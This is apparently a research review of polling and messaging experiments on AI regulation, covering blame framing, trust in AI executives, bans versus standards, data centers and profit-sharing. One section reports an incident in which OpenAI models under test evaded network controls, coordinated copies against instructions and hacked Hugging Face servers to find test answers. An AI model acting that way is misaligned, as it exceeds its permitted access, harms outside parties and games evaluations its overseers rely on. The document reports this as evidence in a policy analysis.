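*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit from the FrameWorks Institute, gives American campaigners advice similar to Diffusion's. FrameWorks, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social problems, recommends naming the concentration of control in corporations and other institutions. In earlier interviews, it found that people tend to blame a harm from AI on whoever misused it, not on the company or the market behind it. A message about corporate power could therefore be new to many people.

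The research behind the advice, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), includes the closest experiments to the ones needed. Between July 2022 and March 2023, FrameWorks Institute randomly assigned 7,867 US adults to read one of many short messages or none. Three of the messages were mainly about blame:

- companies putting private profit before the public interest, with few rules to stop them
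- rich and powerful people using AI to keep their status in a rigged system
- big corporations using their control of AI to increase profits while ignoring harm

The participants then said how much they supported specific rules, including letting citizens sue companies whose AI causes harm, requiring two independent audits of training data, and creating a federal commission to regulate AI. A comparison with the people who read nothing would show whether blame raised support for these rules, but the published graphs cover only what people understood about AI. FrameWorks would probably have reported a clear rise in support, but the missing result is not evidence that blame had no effect.

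A modest effect would have been easy to miss. In the two rounds that included these messages, each group had about 225 people if FrameWorks divided participants evenly. With groups of that size, a yes-or-no question would reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. FrameWorks used rating scales, which are somewhat more sensitive.

One published result comes close to isolating the effect of blaming the powerful. FrameWorks wrote two versions of a message comparing AI's biases to an echo. One attributed the bias to society in general, and the other to a society in which the powerful have most of the control. Compared with reading nothing, the version about society in general increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, and the version about the powerful increased it by 6.5%. FrameWorks does not report a test of the difference between the versions.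 It also wrote both versions using amplification as the metaphor, but reports no similar gain from mentioning power. Blaming the powerful may therefore make people slightly more aware of some harms, but that does not mean it makes them support a law.

The advice to name powerful companies rests instead on interviews with 50 people in August 2024. After reading about corporate power, some began to suggest better regulation of the industry. The interviews had no comparison group, and interviewers may have encouraged such answers by having just raised the subject.

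None of these experiments tested support for rules to prevent catastrophe, and other parts of FrameWorks' strategy might weaken support for such rules. FrameWorks advises campaigners to explain that AI is a tool that humans control and is not conscious, partly because this pushes "existential fears" into the background. A campaign that followed all the advice could increase support for auditing data for bias while persuading people that AI doesn't need to be tested for loss of control.

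Other experiments vary something close to blame. Some proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment let technology firms write the rules, which gives companies power but doesn't accuse them of greed. The information about capital in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* might show whether attention to ownership matters. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which US voters judged quotations about AI from prominent people with the names removed, a good way to separate an argument from the speaker's reputation. But both this test and Seismic's MaxDiff, in which messages about inequality did poorly, measure how compelling people find a message, not whether it changes their minds about a rule.

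### What happens when people hear about China

A message that wins support when people hear it alone may fail once opponents reply. In the United States, the best-known reply is that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have all made this argument.

Most American voters seem unconvinced by the argument that regulating AI would let China take the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters. When asked to weigh safety rules against staying ahead of China, they consistently preferred rules, even at the risk of losing America's lead. The survey cannot show how much the argument reduces support for regulation, because that would require a similar group of voters who had not heard it.

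Britain provides a randomized test, though of a different policy. Diffusion asked a third of its sample how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI. Another third got the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the rest got it with "before China does" added. The share who answered "extremely" or "very" important was 53% for the plain question, 63% for the version mentioning the United States and 55% for the version mentioning China.

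Alarmed Populists reacted most strongly. Only 23% of them called British AI "extremely important" when asked the plain question, compared with 45% when they heard about the United States and 36% when they heard about China. Naming a powerful outsider can change opinion, especially among people who already distrust those in charge. But it made Alarmed Populists keener on building AI in Britain, not on testing it. Resentment of American technology companies could lead to public money for a British competitor, which might build the same dangerous systems.

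The effect of each version also varied by party. The American version raised the share calling British AI very or extremely important by 20 points among Green supporters, but by only 4 among Reform supporters. The Chinese version raised it by 16 points among Reform supporters and lowered it by 3 among Greens. Each comparison uses only a small part of the sample, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that attacking "US tech billionaires" would appeal equally to supporters of both parties, even if both groups dislike billionaires in general.

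### An experiment on blame and catastrophe

No published experiment seems to have tested whether blaming AI companies or their owners increases support for a rule against catastrophic risk. To find out, researchers would need to vary the danger and the blame separately. They could randomly assign US adults to four groups, who would read texts of similar length:

- **Neither.** A text about an unrelated subject.
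- **Danger.** An explanation of how advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its operators' control.
- **Blame.** An account of billionaires getting richer from AI while other people bear the costs.
- **Both.** A shortened version of the danger text followed by a shortened version of the blame text.

Everyone would then say whether they supported a law barring companies from releasing their most powerful systems until independent testers had checked for both dangers. The most important comparison would be between the second and fourth groups. Higher support in the fourth would mean that blaming billionaires had made the warning more persuasive, while lower support would mean that it had distracted people or put them off.

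Researchers could add a second question in which people choose between the testing law and a tax on AI companies, since blame might raise support for the law and still make more people prefer the tax. They could also show half of each group the argument about China first, because Kuo and Gallego found that arguments about costs can outweigh arguments about protecting workers. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

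The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 70% of people who read only about the danger support the law. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 74%, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each of the four groups, or 8,000 in all. Detecting a rise to 73% would take about 3,500 per group. Recruiting on this scale is feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in three countries for an experiment on why AI has not become more politically divisive.

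A large sample would also help reveal opposite reactions. If blaming billionaires raised support by 4 points among Democrats and lowered it by 4 among an equal number of Republicans, the average effect would be zero. A sample of 8,000 would be just large enough to detect that split.

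## Does distrust of AI companies discredit their warnings of catastrophe?

Distrust may discredit the companies' warnings among conservatives, but it does not seem to reduce support for safety rules much. The most direct evidence comes from a few American focus groups in the summer of 2026. Warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince the conservative participants. They took the danger seriously once they heard about a real accident, and they backed specific rules either way.

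Some of the people best known for warning about AI also sell it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wanted the government to require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Altman and Musk have also warned about AI, and about seven in ten young Americans distrust each of them. Most voters cannot check what these men say about AI, so they have to judge the warnings by who is giving them.

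A warning can provide almost no evidence of danger even to a voter who has no particular reason to think it false. Suppose, for illustration, that a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that AI could cause a catastrophe. The voter also thinks an executive would warn of one 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good for business. The warning should then raise the voter's estimate only to about 27%. The same warning from someone who is equally likely to warn of a real danger, but would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, should raise it to about 69%.

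### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics think the warnings are marketing. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay about "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" read like both a threat assessment and "a positioning statement".

Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Safety tests cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. If testing a new system cost $10 million, Anthropic could easily afford it, while a start-up might never release anything. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, complained in August that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licenses. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

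Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to expect all regulation to end in capture, whereas people "outside of this bubble" see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views too simple because the effect depends on the rules, and said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies. An exemption for small developers, for instance, would remove much of the advantage to large ones. If Amodei is right about how most people see regulation, the capture argument may persuade investors and officials more than voters.

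The two suspicions also lead to different views on policy. People who think the warnings are a sales pitch have little reason to want safety tests, while those who suspect regulatory capture may accept that the danger is real and want stricter tests than the companies propose.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, says he believes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is sincere but puts commercial ambition first, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also thinks that nobody can read Amodei's warnings neutrally, because readers interpret them according to whether they already consider him responsible or a huckster.

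Karpf's main target is Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access at AI companies. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose huge fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators paid well by the company's backers will depend on the industry they are judging. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Karpf distrusts the company, and his argument supports government enforcement. His essay shows that a person can coherently hold both views, but a single essay is not evidence of how many people do.

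### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

People who doubt that the warnings are marketing usually point out that many come from outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and shared a Nobel Prize the following year, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal have both warned that AI could escape human control. The idea also long predates the companies. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

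Former employees are harder to dismiss as salespeople, because they have usually given up a good salary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A skeptic can suggest other motives, such as fame or a grudge, but the same marketing plan is unlikely to explain both Coxon's warning and Amodei's.

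A commercial motive does not make a warning false. A tire company profits from warning drivers about ice, but ice is still slippery. The company's motive is only a reason for drivers to look for other evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the public got other evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during a test of their hacking skills, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had tried to keep the models off the internet. The models got around those controls and attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test questions.

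An unreleased research model did most of this. Many copies of it shared discoveries through an improvised message board, though they were supposed to work alone. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably outside their task. The copies ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, but none of it improved their scores.

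Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on July 19, and the company publicly admitted its part two days later. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) appeared in *Fortune* that afternoon. One OpenAI team had already noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening.

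OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is better evidence of danger than an executive's forecast because it embarrassed the company and the victim had reported the break-in before OpenAI did. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated and published their own report, though Karpf quotes a critic who doubts METR's independence, at least from Anthropic. A determined cynic could still see the incident as an advertisement for a very capable hacking model. The incident also fell far short of a catastrophe, since the models were trying to cheat on a test and nobody was hurt.

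### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk as the story developed. It held focus groups with dial tests on July 28 and 29, 2026, and again on August 13 and 20, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and it horrified many of them. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering. They began to talk about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which trucks attack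 people.

The lack of trust in the executives had not prevented support for rules. Already in July, participants backed all six of the policies in the test, whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- tests of AI systems for risks by the Department of Energy
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
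- more say for citizens over data centers

The first three are AI safety regulation in the narrow sense, yet even people who did not fear catastrophe wanted them. They may have had other dangers in mind. A kill switch sounds sensible for almost any machine, and someone worried about hackers or a bad chatbot could easily want incident reports.

People expressed distrust mainly as doubt about enforcement. Conservatives preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. In August, they accepted government rules only grudgingly. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

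Engagious does not name a sponsor or publish group sizes or dial scores. Focus groups rarely have more than about a dozen people, so a few talkative participants can change the result. Engagious also did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. The August groups met two or three weeks later, after more news about the incident had come out, and they may have included people who were easier to alarm.

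Other parts of the script also changed. The July version claimed that AI makes people dumber, which did poorly because users did not think it was happening to them. The August version instead said that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have made some skeptics more receptive even without the part about Hugging Face.

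Even a perfect experiment with these two scripts could not isolate the effect of distrust of the executives. The July script offered a prediction, while the August script described something that had already happened. Conservatives may have rejected the July version because it sounded far-fetched, no matter who said it. The companies' role also changed, from sources of the warning to the ones at fault. Engagious recommends introducing the rules as necessary because the companies do not take safety seriously, so the story may have worked partly by giving people someone to blame. To separate these explanations, Engagious could have told some groups about the incident in Altman's words and others in Hugging Face's.

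### The call for a slowdown

On September 12, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, which would burden AI companies more than tests would. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei. President Trump rejected the idea.

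On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes their theory that competition pushes each company to improve its product as fast as it can. The plaintiffs argue that if the companies agree to go slower, subscribers get less for their money, much as they would if the companies agreed to raise prices.

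The plaintiffs object to AI companies deciding together to slow down, but accept that any company may decide alone to put safety first (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They trace the alleged agreement to July 2026, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement asked governments to support a global slowdown. US courts generally want proof of an actual agreement, and rivals who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one.

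In June, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, the legal writer Nicholas Felstead pointed out that antitrust law might prevent one. Felstead (2026) was responding to an essay on AI that designs its own successors. In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

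The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if the world's most powerful companies control its safety through "private self-serving agreements". This fits awkwardly with a claim for the lost value of a faster chatbot, but it resembles Karpf's position that the danger is real and the companies are the wrong people to manage it. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If the plaintiffs won, companies that wanted to slow down together would probably need a law or a waiver first, so the suit could increase the industry's interest in binding rules.

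### What polls found before and after

In 2026, several pollsters asked about the pace of AI. Hendrix (2026) collected five of the results below in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. The May figure comes from TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is too fast*.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
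| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| Economist/YouGov | May | Americans | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | AI companies should slow down or stop | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | AI companies should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% |
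| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

Only the Economist/YouGov polls can be compared over time, and they found 71% both before the Hugging Face incident and after the executives' call for a slowdown. Neither event seems to have changed overall opinion much, although the October poll covered only registered voters, which could hide a small change, and people who were already worried may have become more so. The stable result is also compatible with the focus groups, because a story can frighten the people who hear it without changing national polls if most of the country has not heard it.

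The Quinnipiac and CBS polls were about a week apart, so the 22-point difference between them probably comes more from wording than from events. Quinnipiac told respondents that the delay would last until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, while CBS asked only about speed.

None of these questions measures whether the public believed the executives, and no published poll seems to have done so. Less than a week after Amodei's essay, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) found in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many people evidently share the executives' stated fear, but they could have acquired it from the executives, from films,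 or from ordinary suspicion of machines.

People can also want AI development to stop without being hostile to AI. In an August survey by the nonprofit Just Capital (2026), daily AI users were the strongest supporters of a pause in development, even though 40% of them thought a resulting economic downturn would be a major problem, compared with 26% of the public. This is some evidence against the idea that resentment drives the demand for a slowdown, but a survey that also measured trust in the companies would be a better test.

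### Which messengers people believe

A direct test of messengers would give people the same warning attributed to different sources, such as Altman, Coxon, a professor or no one, and then ask about both the danger and a particular rule. Engagious did not run such a test. Asking people whom they trust does not replace it, because someone may distrust Altman and still be alarmed by what he says.

The available evidence on AI is mostly about products. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* collected people's comments on AI companies and their chatbots. Respondents' views of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, depended less on the chatbot than on how they already felt about Musk. If warnings work the same way, one from Musk would persuade his admirers and annoy everyone else. But a good reputation can also help. A 79-year-old Democrat in Kansas told Slingshot she would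 be more interested in using Claude because of Anthropic's ethics.

Research suggests that speakers gain credibility when they argue against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read the views of either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. By this logic, OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked another company should be more convincing than Altman's predictions. A call for regulation is harder to judge, because the audience has to decide whether the rules would hurt the company or protect it from competitors.

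The effect of distrusting a source may also fade. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For an article on nuclear submarines, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students no longer connected the argument with its source. Later researchers have found this effect unreliable. Voters also have less chance to forget who gave the warning than the students did, because Altman and Musk are constantly in the news.

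## Do angry voters want safety rules, bans or a share of the profits?

American voters tend to support safety rules, bans and a share of the profits when pollsters ask about each separately. When asked to choose, they prefer mandatory safety standards to a ban on stronger AI by about three to one. No published poll seems to have tested safety standards against a share of the profits, so it is unclear which voters would prefer. Polls also rarely separate angry voters from the rest, and the nearest substitute is age. Young adults, who have turned against AI companies fastest, are keener than older people on taking the companies' stock and less keen on some safety rules.

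### Standards, bans and no regulation

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors regulation, ran the most useful poll on this question. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, using opt-in online panels, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Voters compared three policies, two at a time:

- **No regulation.** AI companies face no new requirements, and users alone are responsible for anything illegal.
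- **Mandatory standards.** Companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced systems, including measures to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control.
- **A temporary ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until research proves that they would be safe.

Respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8% and to the ban by 66% to 21%. When standards were not an option, they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

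Most support for the ban therefore depended on the alternative. Since 63% chose the ban over no regulation and only 21% chose it over standards, at least 42% of voters wanted a ban in the first case but not in the second. The institute concludes that these voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for a ban. That seems right, but the 66% who chose standards do not necessarily oppose a ban. For many of them a ban is the second choice, and they might well accept it if Congress failed to agree on standards.

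The institute says it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but in the full questionnaire, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), these three questions contain no counterargument. The standards option mentions bioweapons and loss of control but no drawbacks of standards. In the published order, these questions follow about 15 others, most of them on AI risks and government oversight, which may have made standards more attractive to voters.

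The word "ban" probably put some people off. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is close to the temporary ban that only 21% preferred to standards. The standards might also amount to a ban, because they require companies to prevent AI from evading human control. In the institute's account of the debate, supporters of regulation argue that nobody has solved that problem yet. If no company could meet the requirement, no company could legally offer its most advanced systems. Voters may have imagined standards that would make AI safer without keeping it off the market.

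The poll's best-known figure is the 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", with 6% disagreeing. This was an agree/disagree question, and people's tendency to agree with the statements they are given probably raised the figure. The question also mentioned no downside or mechanism. The institute notes that an off switch could mean controlling access to chips, withdrawing a system from its users, or cutting the power to a data center, and these would need quite different laws. The forced-choice questions on government oversight, which the tendency to agree affects much less, produced majorities of 62% to 78%. Most respondents therefore do support oversight, but probably fewer than 86%.

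### Why support for stopping AI ranges from 21% to 82%

Other pollsters have found majorities in favor of stopping AI. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. More than two-thirds agreed. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that in November, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, asked people whether they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Quinnipiac University Poll instead gave people four options for what AI companies should do (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

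| Pollster | What people could choose | Alternative | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | Disagree | 82% |
| Data for Progress | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Disagree | More than two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban stronger systems for now | No regulation | 63% |
| Blue Rose Research | Push a button to stop AI from advancing | Not push it | 58% |
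| Quinnipiac | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban stronger systems for now | Mandatory standards | 21% |

Events between June and November may account for some of the variation, but the AI Policy Institute got both the highest and the lowest figure from the same voters on the same days. Support was lowest when people could choose a milder option. Quinnipiac's respondents preferred slowing AI development (47%) to stopping it (30%), and CBS News concluded in September that Americans want to slow it but not stop it.

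Many people also support both a pause and regulation when they don't have to choose between them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI, nearly three-quarters of Americans backed slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause. At least a third must have backed both. A campaigner for either policy could quote the survey accurately and still give the impression that the public had rejected the other.

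### Data centers as a worked example

The AI Policy Institute's questions about local data centers show the effect of the alternative especially clearly, because the wording of the ban stayed the same:

1. Voters chose between no new data centers in their community and data centers with no rules specific to AI. The ban won by 57% to 21%.
2. They chose between the same ban and data centers whose AI systems had to meet safeguards. The ban lost by 38% to 47%.

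An opponent of data centers could accurately report the first result as "Most voters want data centers banned from their communities", and a developer could accurately report the second as "Fewer than four in ten voters want a ban". At least 19% of voters wanted a ban in answer to the first question but not the second. A pollster who asked only one of the questions would have counted either all of these voters as supporters of a ban or none of them.

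The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) says that opposition depends less on data centers themselves than on whether they come with rules. The poll is weaker evidence that voters want AI *safety* rules in particular, because the safeguards included transparency and job protections such as retraining as well as protection against extreme risks, and the institute did not test them separately. A voter worried only about work could have stopped opposing data centers because of the retraining.

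Groups with other aims have found support for data centers under other conditions. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the advocacy group Climate Power, found voters receptive to data centers that run on clean energy. For *Data Center National Polling* (2026), commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI rules, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters in July to choose among three positions. 42% wanted data centers to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect residents, 29% wanted communities to limit construction, and 14% simply supported construction. Voters seem to like almost any reasonable condition, so each sponsor can find support for its own.

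Many objections to data centers also have nothing to do with what the AI does. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked opponents of a local AI data center for their reasons in March, they mainly mentioned electricity costs and water, which the AI Policy Institute's safeguards did not cover. But Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, argues from a June poll that Texans' mixed feelings about AI help explain their opposition, alongside energy costs and public subsidies.

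How a poll question describes data centers matters as much as the conditions it attaches to them. Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters in May that data centers power the internet used for remote work, telehealth and streaming, then asked whether they would favor one in their community. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a probability sample of 1,320 adults in June and July about "new data centers in your area" without that introduction, and let them answer "neither".

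| Poll | How the question presented data centers | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | No description | 14% | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute | No AI rules | 21% | 57% |
| AI Policy Institute | AI safeguards | 47% | 38% |
| Napolitan News Service | Useful for everyday internet services | 49% | 40% |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also has the best evidence on whether hostility to data centers turns into demand for AI regulation. It interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, which could be chance, and the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise. The sharp rise in opposition to data centers therefore came with little new demand for AI regulation,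 though four months may be too short for one to affect the other, and most of those interviewed already wanted more regulation.

Populist resentment of the companies building data centers is also widespread among people who would allow construction. In ARI (2026), 80% agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities in negotiations about data centers, and 78% wanted those companies to pay for upgrades to the electrical grid. Yet only 29% chose limits on construction in the three-way question. Even allowing for people's tendency to agree with survey statements, many voters who resent the companies seem to want better terms from them.

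### Half the stock

Even a radical plan to share AI's profits has majority support. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies hand over half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Fortune (2026) reports that Sanders published the details on June 18, the day the pollster Verasight began asking about the idea. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% of adults supported the transfer when the question attributed it to "a Senator", and 64% when it named Sanders.

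These figures probably overstate settled support. Verasight did not offer "not sure" as an answer, although a third or more of the same respondents chose such an answer on several other questions about AI policy. Most supporters backed the plan only "somewhat" (48% of respondents, compared with 21% who backed it "strongly"). The question also mentioned no drawbacks, while The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the* (2026) lists some, including the violation of property rights and the risk of scaring off investors. People had had almost no time to hear critics of the bill.

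An earlier Blue Rose survey suggests that the general idea of sharing the gains is popular too. The firm asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, reports that the largest group wanted every citizen to own an equal share of those systems, and even more respondents wanted AI companies' profits to go to the wider public. He takes this as evidence of "a bit of a socialist streak". But in that imagined world, the alternative to sharing would be poverty for almost everybody, so the survey doesn't show that people would favor taking stock from companies today.

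There is less polling on taxes. The closest thing to a ranking is a survey by Borwein and colleagues, in which respondents chose regulation and retraining more often than taxes on AI companies. This was true even of those who expected the companies to profit at everyone else's expense. But regulation in that survey was a way to protect jobs, so respondents might have chosen safety rules less often.

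### The futures Americans would accept

A public wealth fund would give people a share of the future that AI companies are planning. Blue Rose's November poll, with slightly more than 2,000 respondents, suggests that many Americans do not want that future in the first place. It asked about outcomes that people in the industry present as success:

- 65% opposed a world without work, while 20% welcomed it
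- 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions
- 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI
- 72% opposed legal rights for AI
- 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI
- 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all

Teslo calls this a rejection of "AI gone right", meaning that many people would still object to the result even if companies solved every technical safety problem. Teslo explains this through gradual disempowerment, in which humans gradually lose influence as AI takes over their jobs and decisions. On this view, people want to keep working and to keep AI under control for the same reason, because workers whom nobody needs have little power.

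The idea would explain why people want both human control and paid work, but the poll doesn't test it. Someone could oppose a world without work because they enjoy their job or doubt that anyone would send the checks. Rules inspired by gradual disempowerment would go well beyond most AI safety regulation, since a system could pass every test for bioweapons and obey its owner perfectly but still put half the country out of work.

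The results are also sensitive to wording. While 58% would push the button to stop AI from advancing, only 45% wanted no superintelligent agents to exist. Stopping all progress now would presumably prevent those agents too, so at least 13% of respondents either supported the button but not a world without such agents, or had not thought it through. The imaginary button would also work instantly, in China as well as in the United States, and nobody would have to enforce it.

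The pollster's connections also matter. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked Blue Rose Research's March report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), as "a Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, pointed out that the report's last slide identified which rhetoric about AI increases support for Democrats. That is a good reason to be careful with the report's description of an economy "rigged for the elite", but it does not show that the numbers are wrong. ITIF's criticism also came months before the November poll.

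A dividend from AI companies is a second choice for people who would rather keep working, much as a ban on stronger AI is for people who prefer standards. Blue Rose's respondents preferred a guaranteed job to a universal basic income. For Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 voters wrote in their own words how people should earn a living and find a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Many suggested caring for other people or learning a skilled trade, and only some questioned whether people should have to earn their income. A campaign that offers angry workers a share of the profits may not be offering what they want most.

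### Rivals or a package?

Americans do not seem to see worker protection and AI safety as alternatives. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll want the government to prioritize both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders). Verasight also found in June that worries about jobs and safety were about equally common: 47% were very concerned about job losses, 48% about AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, and 46% about AI that humans cannot control or shut down.

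Support for the policies overlaps too. In the Verasight survey, 89% wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky system. If 89% support disclosure and 69% support the stock transfer, at least 58% must support both. Support for disclosure was also stronger. Depending on the age group, 47% to 63% strongly supported it, about two to four times the share of the same group that strongly supported the transfer. Many people wanted these rules without trusting the companies, since only 9% believed that the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public.

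Differences by age complicate this picture. The first four rows below come from Verasight and the last two from the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

| View | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the stock transfer (Sanders not named) | 81% | 69% | 66% | 62% |
| Support disclosure of safety tests | 83% | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| Support independent review before release | 84% | 86% | 91% | 94% |
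| Support government power to block risky AI | 80% | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| Oppose a local data center | 70% | 60% | 58% | 57% |
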